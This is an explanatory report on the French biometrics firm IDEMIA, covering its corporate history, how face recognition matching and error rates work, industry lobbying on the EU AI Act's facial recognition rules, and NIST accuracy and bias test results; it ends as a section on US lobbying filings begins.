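# IDEMIA and biometric industry lobbying on the EU AI Act and facial recognition rules

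## The company, its technology and the kinds of use that the law separates

IDEMIA is a French company, based in Courbevoie, just outside Paris, that sells systems for recognising people by their faces, fingerprints or irises. Its customers include police forces, border agencies, airports and private firms. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, regulates several of the uses for which IDEMIA sells face recognition, and the company took part in the debate over those rules. Matthew Cole, who runs its biometrics division, writes in IDEMIA Public Security's *CSR Report 2025*, on corporate social responsibility, that the company will keep contributing to new regulation "as we did in Europe with the AI Act". He does not say what the company asked for or whom it met.

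On 1 October 2026 the division joined a new coalition on biometrics in travel with Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology firm, the airport association ACI EUROPE, the airline association IATA and the aviation IT supplier SITA. Amadeus is also trying to buy the division. IDEMIA's announcement, *New Travel Industry Coalition Calls for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), addresses a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

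### From Morpho Systèmes to IDEMIA

IDEMIA's biometric business descends from Morpho Systèmes, a fingerprint identification firm dating from 1982. The company's own timeline starts earlier, with a 1967 contract to supply fingerprint recognition to a national police force. Sagem, a French electronics company, absorbed Morpho in 1993, and the business passed to the aerospace and defence group Safran when it was formed in 2005. Safran set the business up as a separate company, Sagem Sécurité, in 2007, which was renamed Morpho in 2010 and Safran Identity & Security in 2016.

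Most of the American business came from L-1 Identity Solutions of Stamford, Connecticut, which Safran bought for $1.09 billion in cash on 26 July 2011. L-1 was formed in 2006 by the merger of two biometrics firms, Viisage and Identix, and sold face recognition, fingerprint readers and secure identity documents to governments. It had sold its intelligence consulting arm to BAE Systems a few months before the Safran deal, so Safran bought the identity business, most of which became MorphoTrust USA.

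The other half of IDEMIA, Oberthur, began as a printing house in Rennes in 1842. By the 2000s it made banknotes, bank cards, SIM cards and passports. Advent International, an American private equity firm, bought the card and identity business, Oberthur Technologies, in 2011, while the Savare family kept the banknote printing. In 2016 Safran entered exclusive talks to sell Advent its identity and security division too. The European Commission approved the sale on condition that Morpho's French payment card business went to another owner, according to *Advent's acquisition of Morpho's identity and security solutions cleared*, a notice from CRA, the economics consultancy that advised the parties. The sale closed on 31 May 2017. Advent combined the two companies as OT-Morpho and renamed it IDEMIA that September.

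In June 2025 a Paris judge approved a settlement in which IDEMIA France, formerly Oberthur Technologies, agreed to pay €15,541,130 to end a criminal case over suspected bribery of foreign officials. The investigation centred on Oberthur's contracts with Angola's central bank when it still had a banknote business. According to the Paris public prosecutor, the settlement is not a conviction and involves no finding of guilt (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

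### The break-up

IDEMIA operated as a single company for less than seven years after the combination. In January 2024 it split into three divisions. IDEMIA Secure Transactions makes payment cards and the technology that connects phones and cars to networks. IDEMIA Smart Identity made identity documents and digital identity systems. IDEMIA Public Security took the biometric systems for police, borders, airports and building access. Secure Transactions had by far the most employees, about 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia simplifies operations, creates biometrics, digital id, payments divisions in reorg*.

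IDEMIA sold its Smart Identity division first. In September 2024 it opened exclusive talks with IN Groupe, the former national printing works, whose sole shareholder is the French state. They signed a sale agreement on 10 December 2024, and IN Groupe (2025) announced completion on 1 July 2025. The reported price was about €1 billion. IDEMIA presented the sale as part of an effort to refocus on its two remaining divisions. The group also had heavy debts to service. IDEMIA Group's *Rapport du président sur les opérations de l'exercice*, its management report for 2024, shows an operating profit of €239.5 million and net financial costs of €244.8 million, which left the continuing businesses with a small loss before tax.

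The sale of Public Security is under way but not complete. Bloomberg had reported that the division could be worth €2 billion to €3 billion, and in February 2026 its *Amadeus Said to Eye Bid for Advent's Biometric Security Arm* (2026) named Amadeus and the French defence and electronics group Thales among the interested companies. On 29 April 2026 Amadeus (2026) announced that it planned to buy the division for far less, €1.2 billion. The deal needs approval from regulators and is expected to close in mid-2027. Biometric Update's *Amadeus unveils planned €1.2B Idemia PS acquisition to extend travel biometrics* put the price at 9.8 times the operating earnings expected for 2026, before depreciation and amortisation. Amadeus already owned Vision-Box, a supplier of airport biometrics that it had bought in 2024 for €320 million.

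At the end of 2026, Advent still owns IDEMIA Public Security, as it did in April when Reuters published *Amadeus to buy French biometrics firm Idemia Public Security for $1.4 billion* (2026). IDEMIA Group lists Secure Transactions as its other division. The name "IDEMIA" refers to different things at different dates. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, IDEMIA was a single group that made bank cards, passports and face recognition software. The face recognition business is now the Public Security division.

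That division had revenue of €711 million in 2025 and 3,100 employees (Amadeus gives about 3,300). The group had revenue of €2,402.6 million in 2024. That figure already excludes most of Smart Identity, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly €2.9 billion usually given for 2023.

IDEMIA Public Security earns 40% of its revenue from travel and transport, 40% from police and justice customers and 20% from access control terminals, which open doors for authorised staff. By its own count, it serves more than 600 organisations and has equipment in over 250 airports. Police customers buy fingerprint search as well as face search, so the police and justice share doesn't show how much revenue depends on facial recognition rules.

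### How face recognition works

IDEMIA says its products capture a person's biometric features and compare them with an official database. For faces, this process has four steps.

The first step is capture. A camera takes an image, and software finds the face in it, locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position. Much of the later accuracy depends on this step. An airport gate has fixed lighting and a traveller who stands still and looks at the lens, while a camera on a lamp post captures faces from above, half turned away, in rain or at dusk.

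Next, a neural network converts the image into a template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred entries long. The individual numbers do not correspond to simple features such as the length of a nose. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Systems usually store and search these templates, but may also keep the photographs for human examiners to look at.

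The third step compares two templates and produces a score. A common measure is the cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score near 1 means the templates are very similar. It is not the probability that the images show the same person, though people easily read it that way.

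In the last step, the software compares s with a threshold t, chosen by whoever configures the system, and declares a match when s is at least t. Two photographs of one person taken ten years apart may score low, and photographs of two brothers may score high, so the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap and no choice of t removes every error. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. Two police forces with identical software can therefore get quite different results if they set different thresholds, and an algorithm's accuracy figure means little without the threshold used to measure it.

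### The airport gate and the street camera

At an automated passport gate, the traveller puts a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. The system reads the photograph stored in the passport's chip, makes one template from it and another from the live image, and compares the two. This is biometric verification, or one-to-one comparison, which checks whether the person is who they claim to be. If the gate rejects a genuine passport holder, that person usually has to go to a staffed desk. If it accepts an impostor, someone crosses the border on another person's passport.

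A camera over a shopping street may be connected to a police watchlist. People walking past it have not presented a document or claimed an identity. The software makes a template of each face and compares it with every template on the list. This is biometric identification, or one-to-many comparison, and it has two error rates of its own. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them.

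The size of the database matters a great deal here. If f is the chance that two different people match in a single comparison, then the chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one of N people on the list is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose f is one in a million and the list holds 1,000 people. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes independent comparisons, which is only approximately true.) Each passer-by then has about a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alert, so if 50,000 people walk down the street in a day, the police get about 50 false alerts. If ten people on the list also pass and the system finds nine of them, about 50 of the day's 59 alerts are false. A threshold strict enough to cut f to one in ten million would reduce the false alerts to about five, but the system would also miss more of the ten. At the passport gate, the same f of one in a million would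 give a random impostor a one-in-a-million chance of getting through.

The AI Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. This covers live identification on the street but not a passport gate, which only confirms the identity a traveller claims.

The Act also divides remote identification by timing. It bans police from using "real-time" identification in public places, with exceptions, but allows "post" identification under conditions. Identification is real-time when capture, comparison and result follow one another without significant delay, as when an officer gets an alert while the person is still in the street. The definition also covers short delays, so that police cannot avoid the stricter rules by holding the images for a few minutes, but it does not specify the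 maximum delay. Any later identification is post, as when detectives compare a street camera's image of a robber's face with a database of arrest photographs two days after the robbery.

Live and retrospective facial recognition use the same four steps. The argument for treating them differently is that a live system scans everyone who passes and can lead police to stop someone within seconds, while a search after a crime usually starts from one suspect's face and leaves time for an examiner to check the result. But that difference depends on how investigators use the recording. If they run a whole watchlist against a full day of stored footage, they process the face of everyone who walked by, as a live system would.

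IDEMIA Public Security sells to customers in all of these settings. Its border gates verify travellers' identities. Its police system, MBIS, searches databases of fingerprints, palm prints and faces, and provides workstations where forensic experts compare the results. The company says its video investigation software, Augmented Vision, lets officers go through 72 hours of footage in one hour and can manage 50,000 cameras at once.

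Newer airport products are harder to place in these categories. In 2024 the company helped introduce border control without passports in Singapore. Without a document, a system has no claimed identity to check, so it has to search many stored records for the traveller, which is identification. A traveller who walks up to a gate and looks at the camera is still actively involved, so the process is not remote in the Act's sense. The answer is less certain for a corridor where cameras recognise people as they keep walking, and the company lists the "identification of groups on the move" among its innovations for 2025.

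## What the industry asked for in the AI Act, and what the law says

Live face recognition by police was among the most disputed subjects in the AI Act negotiations. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on the text.

### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission's draft banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They could also use it to find suspects, if the offence was one of the 32 types on the European arrest warrant list and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority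 would normally have to approve each use beforehand, and police could rely on the exceptions only once their country had passed a law allowing them.

The governments kept the exceptions in their joint position of December 2022. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 to remove them. Its text banned real-time identification in public places by anyone, including companies. It allowed identification after the fact only for investigating serious crimes and only with a court's prior approval. It also extended the Act to EU companies that sell banned systems abroad. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions for terrorist attacks and missing people, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

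The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023. According to an official who was in the room, cited in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the negotiators talked through the night and reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning. The negotiators restored the three exceptions in a narrower form and dropped the export clause. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

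### The argument over a ban

Parliament's position in June 2023 was close to what the Reclaim Your Face campaign wanted. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, leads the campaign. In May 2022, the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2022) and 52 other groups wrote to members of Parliament on the campaign's behalf. They asked for the ban to cover companies and all public bodies as well as police, to include post identification, and to have no exceptions. Unlocking a phone or using a passport gate would stay legal.

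Their main argument was that live facial recognition removes people's anonymity in public. People in a street can see each other but mostly don't know each other's names. Because a live system scans every face, it treats everyone who passes as a possible suspect. People who know that a camera can identify them may also stay away from a protest or a place of worship. This argument doesn't depend on the software making mistakes, because a more accurate system would remove anonymity more thoroughly. The letter also mentioned wrongful arrests, China's persecution of Uyghurs and the suppression of protesters in Russia.

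The campaign was collecting signatures for a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if it reaches a million signatures. The campaign said over 70,000 EU citizens had signed by then.

Eurosmart, the Brussels association of the digital security industry, opposed a ban in its November 2022 *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act*. It said it shared the concern about mass surveillance, but argued that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that banning one sets a dangerous precedent. It called the risk that police would use these systems for mass surveillance "very low" because EU countries have independent courts. It also argued that search engines and phones already track people, often under the control of companies outside the EU, and cause much less protest.

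The objection to banning a technology does not fit the proposals very well. Even Parliament's text left face recognition legal for many purposes and prohibited live identification in public places. The comparison with phones is also imperfect, because people can leave a phone at home or change its settings, but they can't do that with their faces. Eurosmart's point about the courts is stronger, though it depends on people finding out that a system has scanned them.

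The paper also gave evidence that biometric identification helps police, but none of it came from live face recognition. Its figure of 138,000 matches in France comes from the national DNA database. Its other figure, of 1,500 terrorists, fugitives, missing people and others, comes from Interpol's face recognition system, which checks images from police forces against stored ones. IDEMIA supplied that system in 2016, according to IDEMIA Public Security.

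### What the trade associations proposed

The first detailed industry objections came in July 2021, when the Secure Identity Alliance, an association of identity companies, published *Artificial Intelligence (IA) Technologies*. The paper concentrated on the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems rather than the police ban. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

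The alliance objected to the checks a system would have to pass before sale. Assessors would need access to sensitive data and to the software, which the alliance saw as a threat to trade secrets and security. It warned that developers might sell weaker versions in the EU to protect their best technology. It also said that the draft did not define "free of errors and complete" training data, and that a system trained on a balanced dataset would still need testing for bias. It wanted the EU to build a large test database and set up its own equivalent of NIST, the US institute that tests face recognition algorithms.

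The final Act softened the rule on training data, which must now be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". It kept a form of outside assessment for biometric systems. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) describes this as compulsory, but under Article 43 a company that fully applies the EU's harmonised technical standards can assess its own system instead. This gives the people who write the standards considerable influence over how the law works. IDEMIA co-edited an international standard on identifying people from images captured without their active participation, though an international standard does not automatically become an EU one.

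Eurosmart's 2022 paper dealt directly with police use. It asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's three exceptions and add four safeguards:

1. The police force operating a system would follow the European data protection board's guidelines on face recognition, justify the size of its watchlist and explain who can add or remove people. Data protection authorities could inspect the logs.
2. The software would have a fixed limit on the number of people in the database, which the operator could not raise.
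3. Operators would have to identify themselves and give a reason for every change to the watchlist. The system would record each change in a log that nobody could alter, and keep the logs for at least 12 months.
4. Governments would notify the Commission before setting up a system and report on it every year. The Commission would decide whether it complied with EU law.

Besides preventing abuse, the second safeguard would have reduced false alerts, because a smaller watchlist produces fewer of them. But all four safeguards dealt mainly with the people on the list and the staff who manage it. None limited how many passers-by a camera could scan, which was the campaign's main concern.

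IDEMIA was prominent in both associations. It had a seat on the Secure Identity Alliance's board in May 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Vision-Box joins Secure Identity Alliance, will advocate for responsible use of biometrics*. Biometric Update's *Idemia and IN Groupe executives to lead Secure Identity Alliance Board* reported that Philippe Barreau, an executive vice president at IDEMIA, became the alliance's chairman in January 2020. The alliance published its objections 18 months later, when he may no longer have been chairman.

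IDEMIA's link to Eurosmart is firmer. Alban Feraud, who worked on regulatory affairs at IDEMIA, was Eurosmart's president from 2021 to 2023, according to a conference biography, Terrapinn's *Alban Feraud*. He was president when the November 2022 paper came out, and may still have been in September 2023, when Eurosmart published its next one. IDEMIA's *Our memberships and academic partners* describes the company as a senior member and a key contributor to Eurosmart's working groups.

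Eurosmart's demands were not necessarily IDEMIA's. Feraud's work at the association centred on digital identity. An undated board list in Eurosmart's *Who we are* also includes Thales, which competes with IDEMIA in biometrics, and chip makers such as Infineon and NXP. According to Eurosmart's *Information package* (2022), members could lead advocacy campaigns, and the association had a task force on the AI Act. The package does not name the companies on the task force.

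### Four demands compared with the law

By September 2023 Parliament had voted and the final negotiations were under way. Eurosmart's *AI act*, a set of comments on Parliament's amendments, contained four demands specific enough to compare with the final law.

| Eurosmart's demand | What the Act says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three exceptions for real-time police use | Article 5 keeps three exceptions, with a shorter list of crimes and more conditions | Met, in a narrower form |
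| Drop the export ban | Article 2 contains no export ban | Met |
| Put no further restrictions on post identification | Article 26 allows it but requires approval for many police searches | Partly met |
| Define verification to include one-to-several matching | Article 3 defines verification as one-to-one, but systems that people actively use fall outside the rules on remote identification | Refused in the definition, largely met in effect |

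Eurosmart had asked for the Commission's original text on real-time use, but the final exceptions are tighter. Police can search for suspects in 16 types of crime instead of 32, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They can use a live system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in an emergency they can start before registering. As in the Commission's draft, a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, police can ask for approval up to 24 hours after starting. The Act does not cap the size of a watchlist, but each approval must limit the people, place and period that a search covers.

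The export ban mattered to companies like IDEMIA, whose predecessor Morpho had sold face recognition to police in Shanghai. Eurosmart argued that the ban would hand the world market to suppliers from countries with weaker privacy rules. It also argued that Parliament had used the wrong legal basis, because the Act rests on the EU's powers over its internal market, not trade. Existing controls on "dual-use" goods, it said, already covered the problem. But the definition Eurosmart quoted from those controls applies to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and a company could argue that its general-purpose face recognition was not designed for that. After the December deal, Amnesty International called it a double standard to let European companies profit abroad from technologies the EU considers too harmful at home.

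Eurosmart objected that waiting for a judge to approve post identification slows down an investigation. The Act partly meets this objection. Police who search for a suspect or a convicted person can request approval up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to a crime, such as an image of an unknown robber. The crime doesn't have to be serious, although Parliament had wanted that requirement. Police still cannot run untargeted searches of recordings, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they cannot make a decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

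The dispute over verification concerned gates at airports and offices, which may compare each face with those of everyone who has registered. Eurosmart called this "one-to-several" matching and wanted the law to treat it as verification, because the people involved have registered and expect the check. The Act instead defines verification as one-to-one. The gates still avoid the stricter rules for remote identification because their users are actively involved. Eurosmart had backed a similar idea in 2022, in an amendment based on a person's "conscious cooperation".

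The Commission has since read "active involvement" broadly. The guidance on its AI Act help site, *Biometrics*, excludes from remote identification a corridor where cameras recognise registered visitors as they walk through without stopping. This largely answers the question about walk-through airport corridors in IDEMIA's favour, at least where passengers have registered. The cameras also capture unregistered people, but the Commission bases its answer on the registered ones. The guidance goes further for stadiums, where a camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans is not "remote" either, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in.

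None of the campaign's three demands made it into the final law in full. The ban applies only to law enforcement, retrospective identification is legal under conditions, and the exceptions remain. EDRi argues that private companies cannot lawfully use remote identification anyway, but that depends mainly on data protection law. EDRi also fears that the exceptions will encourage countries to legalise live face recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. The Act doesn't legalise it by itself, since each country has to pass its own law first and can choose a complete ban.

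### Did IDEMIA influence the result?

Vincent Bouatou, chief technology officer of IDEMIA Public Security, says the company was fully engaged in developing the rules "as the voice of the industry" in *AI Act's Impact on Law Enforcement*, an undated company interview from after Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. He had a reason to play up the company's importance, because he was explaining why police forces should choose IDEMIA over its competitors. Bouatou welcomes the Act, including what he calls a short and clear list of exceptions, and says IDEMIA found few gaps in its own compliance.

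In a later, more modest account, IDEMIA Public Security says it offered its expertise and held a "constructive dialogue" with EU institutions and member states while they prepared the Act. It does not name the governments or officials, or say what changes it wanted.

The EU has a Transparency Register for organisations that try to influence its policies, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. Eurosmart is in the register, as its *Governance & Board members* notes. Web searches turn up no entry for IDEMIA and no record of a meeting about the Act, but they can't replace checking the register itself, so IDEMIA may well have an entry.

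The match between Eurosmart's demands and the law is weak evidence of influence. On the two demands it won most clearly, Eurosmart was defending the Commission's starting point against Parliament, and the governments also wanted to keep the exceptions. Both demands could easily have succeeded without lobbying. Eurosmart did less well on the ideas it put forward itself, which are a better test of influence. Lawmakers did not adopt its definition of verification or its fixed limit on watchlists. The Act's annual reports and registration resemble other parts of Eurosmart's four safeguards, but many people outside the industry also wanted more oversight.

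The evidence for the role of governments is much better. Maggiore and colleagues examined more than 100 documents from meetings of the EU governments' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Sweden, Finland and five other countries later supported France. The final Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This exemption is a larger gap than any of Eurosmart's four demands would have created, and Eurosmart did not ask for it in either paper.

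In late November 2023, France and six other countries also pushed for a longer list of crimes for which police could use live face recognition. Greece wanted to exempt prisons and border areas. Amnesty, which opposed the industry on this issue, likewise blamed "member states' pressure" for Parliament's retreat from a full ban.

This does not rule out influence through the governments. On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights played no role. Eurosmart had made a similar argument about foreign suppliers two months earlier. IDEMIA is a French company and says it talked to member states. But France also had its own reasons, including security at the 2024 Olympics, and other technology companies to protect, such as the AI developer Mistral. Maggiore and colleagues do not mention IDEMIA. Showing that the company changed France's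 position would require evidence such as a letter or meeting record from before the change.

### The rules since 2025

The ban on real-time police use has applied since 2 February 2025. Shortly before that, the European Association for Biometrics held a discussion of the new prohibitions and invited IDEMIA and officials from the EU's AI Office, as Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reported. On 4 February, the Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets the prohibitions, but they do not bind the courts.

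Remote identification systems that the Act does not ban count as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on those systems. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk biometric systems until standards and other support were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would also cover Article 26, so the requirement for police to seek approval for searches of recorded images would start later than planned.

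Eurosmart responded to the Commission's consultations on the package. It welcomed the aim of making EU digital law clearer and more consistent, and commented on the delay, biometric data processing and how the rules should treat changes to high-risk systems. It did not state in its public summary whether it supported the delay.

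## Federal accuracy tests, contracts and lobbying filings in the United States

IDEMIA relies on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when it tells European police forces how accurate its software is. US agencies also buy IDEMIA's systems, and the company lobbies several of those agencies.

### How NIST tests algorithms

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In the one-to-one test, the software compares pairs of photographs. NIST counts how often the software rejects two pictures of the same person (a false non-match) and how often it accepts pictures of two different people (a false match).

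For the one-to-many test, NIST builds a database of faces, called a gallery, and searches it with new photographs. Some show people in the gallery and others show people who are not. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) writes the two identification error rates as FPIR(N, T) for false positives and FNIR(N, R, T) for false negatives. N is the number of people in the gallery, T is the threshold and R is the number of candidates that someone examines. A search for someone in the gallery counts as a miss if the right person scores below T or is not among the top R candidates.

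When the threshold T is zero, the software returns the most similar faces, however poor the match, and a human examiner reviews them. Detectives often work this way. Every search for someone who is not in the gallery then returns wrong candidates, so only the false negative rate is informative. An automatic system needs a high threshold, because nobody has time to review a list of candidates for everyone who passes a camera.

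NIST cannot use the same threshold for every algorithm, because developers score matches on different scales. In 2025 slides by Patrick Grother of NIST, an IDEMIA algorithm scored one pair of photographs 6,803.72 and an algorithm from the American company Paravision scored the same pair 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. NIST therefore adjusts each algorithm's threshold until the false positive rate reaches a fixed level, such as 0.3%, and then compares the false negative rates.

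The 0.3% limit is stricter than it looks because each search covers 12 million people. If a search consisted of 12 million independent comparisons, each could have only about a one in four billion chance of a false match (0.003 divided by 12 million).

NIST publishes separate tables by type of photograph, gallery size and time between photographs. Software that does well on police mugshots may do worse on webcam pictures, profile views or photographs taken more than ten years apart. The best algorithms make so few errors that a tiny difference can move a developer several places in the rankings. In March 2026, an algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth in one category and 14th in another, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

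### IDEMIA's results

IDEMIA has been near the top of NIST's one-to-many tables for years. ID Tech Wire reported that in an earlier round with 75 systems, IDEMIA had a false negative rate of 0.16% on a mugshot gallery of 1.6 million and 0.35% on visa and border photographs. NIST had set the false positive rate at 0.3%. The article presents the second figure as "an accuracy rate of 99.65 percent", which leaves out the false positives.

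In February 2023 IDEMIA led the NIST test that used a gallery of 12 million mugshots, finding the right person in 99.88% of searches. But the Chinese developers CloudWalk and SenseTime and Japan's NEC led the other categories listed in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In mid-2025 IDEMIA ranked in the top ten on mugshots and visa photographs, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*.

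The company made its latest, stronger claim on 13 August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of the one-to-many tests, including all types of mugshot search and the test on visa and border photographs. It said it had cut errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement does not give the error rates. If the old rate was a fraction of a percent, a 40% cut would change the result of very few searches.

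The lead may not have lasted. Accuracy gaps between developers were already narrowing in August, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026). In September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly in the one-to-many rankings, as Singal reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (2026). NIST has since required new participants to reach a minimum standard in one-to-one matching before they can enter the one-to-many test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

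IDEMIA does less well in some fingerprint tests. On a July 2026 NIST score sheet for latent prints, the often partial fingerprints that people leave on objects, its algorithm ranked tenth of 22 at finding the right person but second for search speed.

### From the laboratory to the street

If 100,000 people walked past a camera on a busy street and ten of them were on a police watchlist, the 0.3% false positive rate in NIST's tests would produce about 300 false alerts. With a false negative rate of 1%, there would be about ten correct alerts.

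False alerts: 99,990 × 0.003 ≈ 300

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

About 97% of the alerts are false, although the software is right about 99.7% of the people who pass.

This example may be unfair to the best algorithms, because a police watchlist is usually much smaller than NIST's largest galleries. Suppose police applied the threshold that produces a 0.3% false positive rate with a gallery of 12 million people to a watchlist of 12,000. If the rate falls in proportion to the size of the list, 100,000 passers-by would produce fewer than one false alert on average. But such a strict threshold would probably make the system miss many more wanted people, since street images tend to score lower than posed photographs.

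Accuracy falls sharply when people do not pose. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate at matching a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph. None reached 99% at matching an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk.

NIST's tables can't show how a police force will use the software. The force chooses the cameras, the threshold and the watchlist, and its officers decide what to do after an alert. An officer who checks the match carefully instead of trusting the computer may prevent a wrongful stop. Grother notes in his slides that the tests are not a certification.

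Accuracy results from actual police work are scarce. The US Commission on Civil Rights found in 2024 that no comprehensive data exist on the accuracy of the face recognition that police use, according to *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025). The figures that police do publish can be hard to interpret. Tracol reports that Austrian police used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, or one for every seven uses, but many of the people they searched for may not have been in the database.

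### Differences between demographic groups

In 2019 NIST published a study of how the accuracy of facial recognition algorithms varies with sex, age and race or country of birth. NIST said it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others.

On its Privacy SOS website, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts cited the study as evidence of widespread bias. It noted that most of the algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces and also showed bias against women and older people. In police work, a higher false match rate for one group puts its members at greater risk of becoming suspects by mistake.

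The industry replied that the differences were large as ratios but small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* accepted that some one-to-one algorithms had false match rates up to 100 times the baseline for people from East Africa. But it said almost all the rates were still below 1%, except in comparisons involving Somalia. On US mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The association cited one algorithm with a rate of 0.025% for Black men as an example.

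This is a good answer for a passport gate, where each traveller goes through one comparison, but it is weaker for police searches, because the chance of a false match grows with each comparison. At 0.025% per comparison, a search against 1,000 people from the same group would have about a 22% chance of producing a false match. Police can use a stricter threshold, but if the ratio between groups stays the same, one group will still get most of the remaining errors.

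According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the NIST study also found "undetectable" differences in false positives in the most accurate one-to-many algorithms. This may be the basis for a claim by Vincent Bouatou, chief technology officer of IDEMIA Public Security. In the interview in which he welcomed the AI Act, he said that the company's identification algorithms are so good that "biases can no longer be measured", and that independent testing supports this.

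"Undetectable" does not mean zero. Suppose NIST ran 10,000 searches for people outside the gallery from each of two groups, and the true false positive rate was about 0.3%. It would expect about 30 errors per group, and chance alone could easily produce 25 in one and 35 in the other. A test of that size would reveal a threefold difference but could miss a modest one. (These numbers are invented.)

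NIST still measures bias in one-to-one algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. NIST compares good portraits of different people from the same group, which is a hard test because such people often look more alike. It sets each algorithm's overall false match rate at 0.003%, then divides the rate for the worst group by the rate for the best, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between groups.

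*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic differences persisted in the field as a whole in the September 2026 one-to-one results. IDEMIA may do much better than average. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported that in 2022 the company said it had the fairest results among the 100 most accurate one-to-one algorithms, with near-identical false match rates for different groups.

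Bouatou's claim was about identification, so these one-to-one results do not settle it. NIST expects the same differences to appear in one-to-many searches, and to grow, if the software compares a face with each record in turn. Some algorithms work differently, so NIST says they need separate tests. IDEMIA Public Security said in August 2026 that its identification algorithm was in the "top tier" for fairness on false positives. That ranking supports a claim of low bias compared with competitors, but it cannot show that the bias is too small to measure.

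Bouatou's wording is also too broad because it covers false negatives, which NIST says depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of people with dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can get a bad angle on someone very tall or short. A system can therefore fail to recognize people in some groups more often, even if its algorithm works equally well on good photographs of everyone.

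The US Federal Trade Commission acted against a similar claim in January 2025, Tracol notes, when it prohibited IntelliVision, another face recognition company, from falsely claiming that its software was free of gender and racial bias. IDEMIA has stronger test results than IntelliVision, but they support a narrower claim than Bouatou's.

### The American business

IDEMIA describes its US customers as local, state and federal police, motor vehicle departments and homeland security agencies. Much of this business came with Safran's purchase of L-1. The company produces driver's licences for motor vehicle departments, and many Americans use a licence as their main identity document. The IDEMIA Group runs the licence business separately from Public Security, so Amadeus apparently does not plan to buy it.

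IDEMIA is one of the companies that enrol travellers in PreCheck, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) programme that gives approved passengers faster airport screening. Applicants pay a fee and provide fingerprints and identity documents, and the TSA decides which applicants to accept. IDEMIA also supplies the TSA with checkpoint machines that read a traveller's identity document and compare its photograph with a live picture. This is verification, so it avoids most of the problems of searching a large database.

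IDEMIA's police customers use its software for identification. According to Tracol, New York City police reportedly used face recognition 22,000 times between 2017 and 2021, though Tracol does not indicate how many of these searches used IDEMIA's software. Some American legislatures have banned or suspended police use, while others have set conditions. In Virginia, local police can search without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime. The Commission on Civil Rights found no explicit laws regulating the use of face recognition by federal agencies.

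For IDEMIA, then, decisions in Washington about budgets and purchasing can matter as much as legislation on face recognition.

### What the lobbying filings disclose

US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter how much money was involved, which subjects they raised and which parts of government they contacted, but not what they asked for.

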